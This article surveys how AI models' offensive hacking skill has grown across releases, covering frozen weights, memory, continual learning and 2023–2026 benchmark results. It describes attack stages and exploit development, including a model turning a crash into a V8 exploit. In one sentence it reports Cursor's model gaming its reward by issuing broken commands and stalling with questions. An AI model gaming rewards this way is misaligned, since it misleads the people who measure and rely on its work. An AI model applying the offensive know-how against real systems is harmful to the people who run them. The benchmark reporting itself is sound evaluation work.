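# How AI Hacking Skill Grows from One Model Release to the Next

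## What changes when a new AI model is released, and what stays fixed until the next one?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes more of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do AI agents, in which extra software lets the model run commands, read source code and, if asked, attack a computer network. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models for hacking skill since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks in 2024. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, work that takes human professionals days. These gains came with new models, not from any one model improving while people used it.

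### Weights, training and use

What a model can do depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Each weight controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network's output becomes useful. Developers train in stages, and the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists pretraining on huge quantities of data, midtraining to bridge pretraining and the later stages, fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever succeeded. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

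A model is released when its developer picks a checkpoint and makes it available to users, whether the version number moves by a little or a lot. After that, the model's weights don't change. The model uses them to produce each answer without altering them, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model name refers to one fixed snapshot and that any update ships under a new name. The software that serves the model can still change, including the filters that screen requests and the rules for picking each next word. A user who thinks a model behaves differently this week may therefore be right, even though its weights are the same.

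One obstacle to updating a model's weights continuously after release is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what the network could do before. Researchers disagree about how serious this still is. Transformer cites some evidence that larger language models forget more, while the essay on continual learning argues that size and pretraining have greatly reduced the problem, since otherwise the usual sequence of very different training stages would not work. That argument is good for training runs that a developer plans and checks, but weaker for a stream of unsorted conversations with strangers, some of whom would try to corrupt the model on purpose. Cost is another obstacle, especially if every user had a separately updated copy.

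Safety testing also depends on the weights staying fixed. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the normal order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen first, an institute tests the same model that the public will use. If the weights changed afterwards, the test report would describe a model that no longer existed. Hacking scores likewise apply only to the set of weights that was tested.

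### Session memory, saved notes and changed weights

People say a model has "learned" something in very different situations. For example, an agent testing a company's network might discover that the login page reveals which usernames exist.

The discovery stays in the context window, the text the model can read at one time, and the model can act on it for the rest of that session. The model no longer has access to it after the session ends.

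The agent can also write the discovery to a file. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, is similar. Every session begins with a fresh context window, and instruction files and self-written notes carry knowledge across, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Transformer compares this to the man in *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The notes belong to the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, notes and repeated attempts. They are easier to correct than the model's weights, because anyone can delete a bad note but there is no reliable way to remove a single bad habit from the weights.

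If a developer trained the model on this discovery and thousands like it, the model's weights would change, and it might then check for the same leak on any login page without a saved note. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses θₙ for the weights at step n and sₙ for the context and memory that go with them. Session memory and saved notes change only s, so θₙ₊₁ = θₙ, while training changes θ.

Developers could change θ in two ways. In batch retraining, the industry's current method, they train a model offline and ship the improved version as a new release. In continual learning, or learning on the job, a model's weights undergo lasting improvement from its own experience while it is in use. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues use the second term more broadly in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, counting session memory and saved notes as levels of continual learning, along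 with weight changes. Like the narrower definition, theirs excludes new versions from the developer, which lack "continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience." The narrower definition is more useful for identifying what hackers' tools still lack, because session memory and notes are already widely used.

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, comes close to having a model that learns on the job, because it frequently retrains its Composer model on the work that users do with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle, which takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from sessions with the current checkpoint, converts users' reactions into rewards, computes new weights, runs its test suites and, if the results are good, deploys the new checkpoint.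 This is still batch retraining, because each checkpoint stays fixed while it serves users. But the experience does come from the job, and if the cycle took only a few seconds, the difference between batch retraining and learning on the job would hardly matter.

### One model's year

Otter 1, an invented model, follows the usual pattern. Its developer finishes training it in January, on data that ends the previous autumn. In February, the developer and an outside institute test the final checkpoint, including its hacking skill. The developer releases it on 1 March.

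In April a security researcher publishes a new way to attack a common brand of mail server. Otter 1's weights contain nothing about it. If a user pastes the article into a session, or saves it in a file for the agent to read, Otter 1 may then use the technique quite well, but this doesn't improve the model for other users. Otter 1 also fails at a certain kind of puzzle in thousands of sessions over the summer, and in August it is no better at it than it was in March.

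Meanwhile, the developer has collected records of those failures, built practice tasks around them and trained a successor on newer data. By June it has an internal checkpoint that beats Otter 1, but nobody outside the company can use it. Otter 2 comes out in September. Customers who switch get the whole improvement at once, while those who stay with Otter 1 get none of it until the company retires the old model the following winter. A chart of skill against time would show a flat line for Otter 1, then a step up to Otter 2.

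Real developers often move faster than this. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026). Developers also build models between releases that the public doesn't see. Charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 include three internal models, from August, September and November, that it had not released, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Skill can also jump without a new model name. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed a simulated network that the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

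### From a flaw to an attack

A typical attack on an organisation begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which machines and programs the target runs. The attacker then gets in, perhaps through a software flaw or an employee who opens the wrong attachment. Once inside, the attacker steals passwords and uses them to reach other machines (lateral movement). Finally, the attacker copies out the data or does the intended damage, and all of these steps are more likely to succeed if nobody notices them.

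*Introducing SOLVE+*, from the AI testing company Irregular, describes a scoring system that divides hacking into six capabilities: reconnaissance, finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning the whole operation. Irregular applied the system to an exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It rated lateral movement to a second machine as the hardest step, where a model could get stuck even if it were excellent at finding vulnerabilities.

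A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to make a system do something its owner did not intend. For example, a program might set aside room for 64 characters but never check the length of its input, so a longer input spills into neighbouring memory and crashes the program. An attacker who notices this has found a vulnerability, but so far can do little more than crash the program. To build an exploit, the attacker has to work out what is in that memory, arrange for something useful to be there, and overwrite it precisely enough that the program runs the attacker's commands. Modern systems deliberately make this harder, for instance by placing parts of a program at random locations in memory.

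*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turned a crash into a working exploit. The model started with a five-line input for V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The input crashed only a special developer version of V8; the ordinary version reported a harmless error. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying cause and wrote a variant that read memory it should not have been able to read. It extended this until it could read any location it chose, then made the program run a command. The researchers had switched off several standard defences for the test, and the exploit no longer worked when they turned them back on.

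### Three kinds of test, and what each leaves out

Capture-the-flag tasks are the oldest and simplest kind of test. Each is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. They are easy to repeat and mark, and AISI also uses such tasks to estimate time horizons, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes with a stated probability. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But a puzzle tests one skill in isolation, usually on a small program with a planted flaw. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* points out that models that do well on single tasks often fail when they must put tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

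Exploit-building tests use real software with real past flaws. ExploitGym has 898 tasks from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and in the main experiment it has two hours to turn these into an exploit. To prove the exploit works, it must retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running code without permission. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the first one used the intended flaw, because agents quite often break in through a different one.

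ExploitGym supplies the flaw, so it measures little of the skill of finding one. It also omits Windows and phones, and gives no credit for partial progress. Its failures are hard to interpret because the model may have refused on safety grounds, or the flaw may be impossible to exploit. Other tests fill some of these gaps. *ExploitBench* (2026) scores 16 achievements separately, from reaching the flawed code to gaining full control. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) covers Windows as well as Linux, and finds that agents commonly cause a crash but get no further. This matters when comparing scores with those from CyberGym, an older test on real software that mainly counts a crash as success. None of these tests covers what an attacker does after taking over the machine.

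Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an attack must run through many linked steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, from reconnaissance through stolen passwords and lateral movement to the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. But the attacker starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to trick an employee to get in. Nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

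Those omissions make a large difference. When *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI defenders to simulated networks, the attackers' success fell sharply. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. AISI itself concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and says it cannot tell how well the model would do against a well-defended one.

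When a frozen model is tested, its weights don't change during an attempt, however many hours the attempt lasts and however many notes the agent takes, and the next attempt starts from the same weights. Yet scores have climbed steeply from one release to the next, even though one line of argument holds that the lack of learning on the job should have kept AI from becoming a dangerous hacker during those years. If every released model is frozen, where does the measured growth in hacking skill come from, and does it matter that none of it happens on the job?

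## Why would an AI need to learn on the job to be a dangerous hacker?

An argument that it does matter could run as follows:

1. Skilled work depends on learning from experience.
2. Frozen models cannot learn from experience.
3. Hacking is skilled work of this kind.
4. Therefore, frozen models will not become dangerous hackers.

Nobody seems to have published this whole argument about hacking. Its parts come from a wider debate about when AI will be able to do most human jobs, and people who accept one part don't necessarily accept the conclusion. Some of them expect AI to become extremely dangerous.

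The argument is incomplete, because experience can come before a job as well as during it. A surgeon who stopped learning today could still operate tomorrow. A model's training is also a kind of experience, and each new release has had more of it. So the sceptic has to claim that skilled work requires learning on the job, and that nothing learned beforehand can replace that learning.

### Learning by doing

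Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has made a claim like this several times. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending perhaps a hundred hours building small language model tools to help produce the podcast. He asked the models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and draft essays with him, and rated them five out of ten. A human editor who started at that level would improve over months of feedback. The models improved within a session, but what they learned did not carry over to the next.

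Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves the room. The next, who has never touched a saxophone, reads notes on what went wrong and then tries. Patel used the example again in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, arguing that even an endless line of students could not write notes that would let a beginner play well on the first attempt.

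The saxophone example is less convincing for hacking. Much of what a saxophonist knows is hard to put into words, but a hacker works mostly with source code, commands and error messages, which a model can read and save. Patel concedes that written summaries work better in software engineering because so much of it is text. But he also found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. A hacking agent could easily make the same mistake. It might record that it had avoided a certain machine but not that the machine was a trap.

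Patel's conclusions are about how useful AI will be, and when. In June 2025 he thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a human by 2032. None of this implies that frozen models are safe, and he says in the same essay that it makes sense to prepare for a hostile superintelligence arriving in 2028.

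In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel asks why AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and spreadsheets if models were about to learn such things on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a typical job includes hundreds of such small local skills, too many for anyone to build a training programme for each.

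Hacking involves some local skills too. A bank may run software that exists nowhere else, on a network that only its own staff understand. But many organisations run the same operating systems, browsers and mail servers, so a developer can teach a model about these once and every copy will know it. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train models in advance on common tools such as browsers and terminals, which are also a hacker's main tools. His argument therefore applies best to the later stages of an attack, when the intruder is inside an unfamiliar network.

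### Whether reading can replace training

Sceptics also argue that notes would fail even for knowledge that people can write down. Suppose a developer trained a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed, then froze the model and put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. The sceptics predict that the model could not solve hard problems that the textbooks didn't directly answer.

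Their reason is that a model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, and within a single pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Some ideas also have to be understood in order. In linear algebra, for example, understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. If understanding a sentence takes more sequential steps than the model has layers, one pass is not enough.

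The model can get further by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. With L layers and T written tokens, it could in principle perform up to L × T steps in sequence. But a result from the last layer can reach the first layer of the next pass only as a written token, and the model must interpret that token and the textbooks with the same weights as before. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in September may be easy by November.

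Nobody appears to have run this experiment, and there are good objections to the prediction. Developers could use reinforcement learning to train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try another when one doesn't help. Once the model had a good short explanation of a matrix, it could start from that instead of working through the textbook again. The sceptics doubt that any explanation could be good enough for a whole field of unfamiliar ideas, though they accept that a frozen model might imitate a very small amount of human learning.

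The sceptics also make a concession that matters more for hacking. They accept that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a hundred years of reading day and night, could complete an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new, by combining things they already knew in new ways.

Much of hacking probably involves applying known concepts to new details. GPT-5.4's exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine, for example, followed a progression that people who write browser exploits know well. Spectre, an attack disclosed in 2018, recovers secrets from the traces a processor leaves when it runs instructions ahead of time on a guess. It would be a closer match for the linear algebra experiment, because a model trained only on earlier text would have had to grasp an unfamiliar kind of flaw. But criminals can do great damage without inventing anything like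 Spectre, so even if the sceptics are right about linear algebra, their prediction rules out only a small part of hacking.

### Slow learners and opponents who adapt

Another sceptical argument is that AI needs far more experience than people do to learn a skill. AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, far more than any real professional, would have about 23 years of practice. AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. Some sceptics conclude from such comparisons that the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human mental work) by the end of 2032 is less than one in 1,000.

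AlphaStar learned inefficiently, needing 60,000 years of play to become very good, but it could play many games at once, so its training took far less time than that. A similar approach could work for hacking wherever a developer can build practice targets cheaply and check automatically whether an attack succeeded. It would work less well where the practice has to involve real people, such as a large company's security staff.

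After AlphaStar's training ended, its win rate eventually levelled off. Some leading players suspected this was because the top league had only about 200 players in each region, who met AlphaStar repeatedly and learned how to beat it. A program that has stopped learning may have the advantage in a match of five games, but over a hundred games spread across a month, the advantage would probably pass to a human who can study it.

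The best reason to think that learning on the job matters in hacking may be that defenders can adapt. A security team that faced the same model for months could learn which tools it tried first and what its traffic looked like, and set traps for it. A human attacker would notice that the old tricks had stopped working and change tactics. A frozen model could do the same if its notes recorded the failures, but its underlying tendencies would not change.

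Many attacks, though, are more like the five-game match than the small league where AlphaStar's opponents met the same program repeatedly. A criminal group can try the same method on thousands of organisations, most of which have never seen it before, and give up on the ones that resist. The group can also switch to a newer model when one comes out.

### How good a hacker has to be

Frozen models could be dangerous even if they never matched the best human hackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can be effective attackers without being experts. Attackers are willing to fail repeatedly, and when each attempt costs little, they need only a few successes to make a profit.

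Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into any one company and each attempt costs $2. An attacker who tries 300 companies spends $600 and has about a 95% chance of at least one success (0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05), even if the agent learns nothing from one attempt to the next.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures have no other consequences. Neither is true of 300 attempts on a single, well-guarded company. If the agent doesn't understand the company's login system, it may fail the same way every time, and each failure gives the security team another chance to notice. Learning on the job would help most in this situation, and much less in a campaign against many weak targets.

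An agent doesn't need to carry out the whole attack, either. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* points out that a model can change the economics of an operation by speeding up the steps that usually hold attackers back, while a human directs the rest. Irregular is especially concerned about small organisations. A software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from expert hackers today because there are few of them and they have better uses for their time. It could lose that protection even if no model becomes an expert.

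Heelan (2026) is a security researcher who ran his own experiments on generating exploits. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he advises people to assume that a group's ability to break into networks will soon depend on how many tokens it can process rather than how many hackers it employs. He presents this as a scenario to prepare for, not a certainty. If he is right, a group could make up for some of its model's inability to learn on the job by running more copies of it.

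### The case that frozen models are enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that continual learning is necessary. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026, he argues that two existing kinds of learning may largely substitute for it. Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has. Its context window then lets it adapt to the task, and he says a million tokens can hold what would take a human days or weeks to read. He isn't sure that this will be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he expects it to provide most of what is needed. He adds that maybe all of the national security implications could arrive without continual learning. He also thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

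Programming is his main example. A new employee might need six months to understand a large body of code, while a model can read it at the start of a session. Patel objects that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. That seems right, but hacking is closer to programming than to video editing in this respect. An attacker who has a program's source code can give all of it to the model. A company's internal network has no equivalent written record, but the attacker's scans and commands return text about it as the attack goes on.

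Amodei sells frozen models, so he benefits if they are sufficient, and some of his evidence is impressions from inside his own company. Patel reminds him of a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but completed about 20% less. The study is a fair reason to doubt people's own reports of whether a tool helps them, but this is less of a problem in hacking tests, which record whether the exploit worked.

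Patel's own ratings also provide a little evidence that models can improve without learning on the job. In June 2025 he gave them about five out of ten for tasks that included choosing clips from transcripts. By the time he spoke to Amodei, he rated their work on clips at perhaps seven. These are offhand numbers, but the newer releases were better even though no model had learned his preferences by working with him in the meantime.

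Other researchers agree with Patel that learning on the job is valuable but think that different weaknesses usually hold AI back first. In mid-2025, AI agents could not match human programmers who had three hours to work on a problem. The agents typically got confused or managed the work badly, and a better memory of last month's work would not have fixed that. This view would explain why companies put their effort into more capable releases, since updating weights during use would have been a lot of trouble for a modest gain.

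These researchers also see the difference between human and machine learning as one of degree. Humans are better at judging whether they have done something well, and they learn more from each attempt. AI is improving at both. Some of that judgement is easy in hacking, because an exploit either runs the attacker's command or it doesn't. It is much harder to judge whether an intruder has gone unnoticed, since a good defender may watch quietly for days.

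Developers can also make up for inefficient learning by spending more. One estimate puts the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ basic arithmetic operations. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, which researchers in 2025 expected soon, would equal about 3,300 lifetimes. The developer pays for it once and can then run as many copies of the model as its computers allow. But more computation helps only if the model has something to learn from, and it will learn little about defenders from practice networks unless the defenders in them behave realistically.

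The main objection to this view is that some long tasks do depend on building up experience. When an Anthropic model played Pokémon, it got stuck in loops and had to relearn the same things dozens of times. An attack that lasts for weeks might go wrong in a similar way. However, newer frozen models kept improving at long attacks in AISI's tests on simulated networks, which shouldn't have happened if this were already the main limit on hacking.

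### What happens as the gap between releases shrinks

The notes a model writes, combined with new releases, might provide most of what people want from continual learning. The notes hold local knowledge, such as where a company keeps its documents, while general ability rises with each release. A new model can read its predecessor's notes and continue from there.

Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of essential notes on each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. By then its developer may have released a better model, which can shorten the notes and continue the work.

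Batch retraining becomes more like continual learning as the time between releases shrinks. If the developer released a new model every day instead of every 50 days, each time training it on the latest work, the difference would be smaller, and with hourly releases it would be smaller still. Cursor already does something similar every five hours. Humans may also learn this way, since the brain seems to hold recent events in a temporary store before building them into long-term memory.

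For most models that delay is still months. It depends on T, the time between releases, and D, the time from the end of data collection for a release to the release itself. If someone publishes a new hacking technique at a random moment, the next data collection ends T/2 later on average, and the release comes D after that. The average delay is therefore D + T/2, and the longest is D + T. If T and D are both four months, a new technique takes six months on average to reach a released model's weights, and at most eight.

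Releasing a new model every month would reduce the average only to four and a half months, because D would still be four months. To approach continual learning, a developer would have to train and test much faster as well as release more often. Testing might be harder to speed up than training for a model that could help criminals.

The delay matters little for a technique that someone has clearly described in public, because the model can look it up. It matters more when the model needs practice to use the technique well. Some experience would never reach the weights. If an agent spends a week inside one company's network, the developer may never see the records, or may have promised not to train on them. Even with permission to train on them, a week of records from one customer is very little data for changing a model's weights. A human hacker would remember that week and use the experience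 on the next target.

Batch retraining still includes repeated practice, because each change to the weights during reinforcement learning builds on earlier ones. Unlike the beginners in the saxophone example, a released model has already practised. But it can't update its weights from practice on its current job, against the defenders it faces there.

Patel says Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from being used, he argues, a developer that waited that long would lose four months of experience to competitors. He expects this to pressure companies to release their best models sooner, which would leave less time to check whether those models could help with attacks.

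### Continual learning in products by December 2026

No leading AI company appears to have released a model that updates its own weights while in use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, written in early 2026, says that none of the most advanced models could do this, and in August Patel still described it as a future development.

Cursor's programming model is still the closest thing to an AI that learns on the job. According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor first described its five-hour retraining cycle in March 2026. Cursor learns from real users because it finds a computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. The same is probably true of hacking, where a developer can copy a mail server exactly but has to guess how its administrator would react.

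The gains from the faster cycle were modest. daily.dev reports that users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, while delays fell by 10.3%. The model also learned to cheat by issuing broken commands to avoid low scores and asking unnecessary questions to put off making edits. These results come from one company and one kind of work, but they suggest that a short retraining cycle doesn't automatically produce fast improvement.

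Researchers have built small models that do change some of their weights as they read. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs from Google researchers. Titans has a separate memory network that updates most strongly when the input is surprising. In Hope, parts of the model change at different speeds, so some retain information longer. In one experiment, models had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. A model that relied on its context window alone lost much of the first language after learning the second, while the version with three levels of memory kept nearly all of it.

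The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Both are tiny compared with the leading commercial models. The experiments mainly tested whether a model could remember what it had read. A hacker that learned on the job would also have to get better at breaking into systems by trying to break into them.

Cost is another obstacle. A company can serve thousands of users cheaply from one set of weights because its chips process their requests together. Patel cites a rough calculation that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently when processing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. Someone with a personal set of weights might pay over a hundred times as much for the same work. A large organisation, and perhaps a government's hacking unit, could generate enough traffic to avoid this, but a lone criminal could not.

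Companies also have to trust the updates. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists some requirements for this, including user privacy and a way to restore earlier versions. It predicts that weight updates will catch on first in valuable, high-volume work with clear feedback. Programming fits that description, and so does searching for software flaws, which both defenders and attackers do.

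Continual learning may not take long to develop. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates how soon researchers might make another advance as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *a* years a *t*/(*a* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. This is a crude way to forecast research, and continual learning might need a smaller or larger advance. In December 2025, Patel predicted that companies would probably release early versions of continual learning in 2026, and that learning as well as a human does could take another five to ten years.

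## How much better at hacking has each new release been?

Some new releases have been much better at hacking than their predecessors, and others only slightly better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was "slightly stronger than GPT-5.5", according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, repeatedly took over a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to take over.

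Releases can be compared only by their scores on the same test. GPT-4 scored 87% on one test in 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on another in 2026, although GPT-6 Astra is a far better hacker. A test can also change while keeping its name. ExploitGym had 898 tasks when its creators described it and 869 when Anthropic used it in September 2026. Irregular first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges in its FrontierCyber test, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model solved 34 of 226.

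### GPT-4 and the first benchmarks, 2023 to 2024

The best-known early experiment is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), by Fang, Bindu and colleagues. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet fixed. The researchers collected 15 of them, in websites and other open-source software, and gave each model a web browser, a command line and the public description of each flaw. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts. GPT-3.5, eight open-weight models and two standard hacking tools exploited none.

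Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%). It could exploit a flaw it was told about, but it was poor at finding one on its own.

Critics noted that the agent could look up working exploits for many of these flaws on the web, which is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 invented its attacks. But GPT-3.5 had the same web access and failed every time, so GPT-4 was clearly more capable, even if its advantage was partly in finding and adapting other people's work.

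Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional competitions, appeared in August 2024. It rates each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Without hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, GPT-4o 12.5% and Claude 3 Opus 10%, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only three more tasks than Claude 3 Opus. None of the models solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours.

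AISI's early results were similar. In May 2024 it reported that several leading models could solve simple challenges meant for secondary-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Its researchers later ran GPT-4o on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated company network, with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt. GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps. With the same budget, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8.

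### Rising scores on puzzles in 2025

The best score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Most models still scored below 25% at the end of 2024, and the biggest gains came in the second half of 2025.

Anthropic reported that the share of Cybench tasks its models solved, given ten attempts at each, rose from 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 76.5% for Sonnet 4.5 in September. OpenAI reported an even faster rise on its own capture-the-flag tasks, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

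OpenAI's scoring rule is generous, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains. The company runs each task 16 times and estimates the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. If a model solves a task with probability p on a single attempt, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)¹². If every task were equally hard, a score of 27% would mean a p of about 2.6%, and a score of 76% would mean a p of about 11%.

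These numbers show how a model that still fails most of the time can get a high score. They are not estimates of how often either model succeeded, because real tasks vary a great deal. Whether the high score is misleading depends on whether the attacker can tolerate the failures.

Public puzzles have another weakness: their solutions end up on the web and then in training data. Irregular therefore keeps some of its tasks private. The hard ones require a model to, for example, combine several flaws or work out an undocumented network protocol. Models scored close to zero on these until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular also changed the scaffolds during that time, so the new weights don't explain the whole rise. It attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data and better tools around the model.

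Completing a whole attack remained much harder. Irregular found that the models could usually write the right command but lost track of the network they were in.

### Whole networks in spring 2026

AISI's puzzle suite has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. Every leading model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so scores on those no longer differ between releases. Scores still differ on the expert tasks, which include writing exploits for memory flaws, breaking encryption and unpacking disguised malware. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 48.6%.

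OpenAI's score rose 19 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is within the margin of error. AISI averaged the results of five attempts at each task, and all four percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, which would mean 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105 attempts. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded three more times than Mythos Preview. AISI's first report gave Mythos Preview 73%, which would have put it ahead of GPT-5.5.

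A later release is not always better at hacking. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but scored 20 points lower. Anthropic develops several lines of models side by side, and Mythos is the strongest of them at hacking.

"The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent starts without any passwords. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, while AISI found that Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 and never finished.

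Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If two equally good models had three successes between them in 20 attempts, a given model would have all three about one time in ten (120/1,140). The difference in the average number of steps completed is better evidence because it also uses the failed attempts, although some steps are much harder than others.

GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. A later report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. That checkpoint was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Earlier models had got stuck in the office computers that lead to the control system, so their failures were weak evidence about whether AI could attack industrial equipment.

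"The Last Ones" soon became too easy to measure further progress. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, nearly complete the whole simulation. A model twice as good as either would therefore score about the same.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which also tests whole attacks, left models more room to improve. A run counts only if the model completes the attack from start to finish. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. Anthropic reported 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different companies are comparable.

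Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic described the gain that way. Both models are far ahead of Opus 4.8, so comparing Mythos 5 only with the Opus line would show a large jump, most of which came two months earlier with Mythos Preview.

### From Mythos 5.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra

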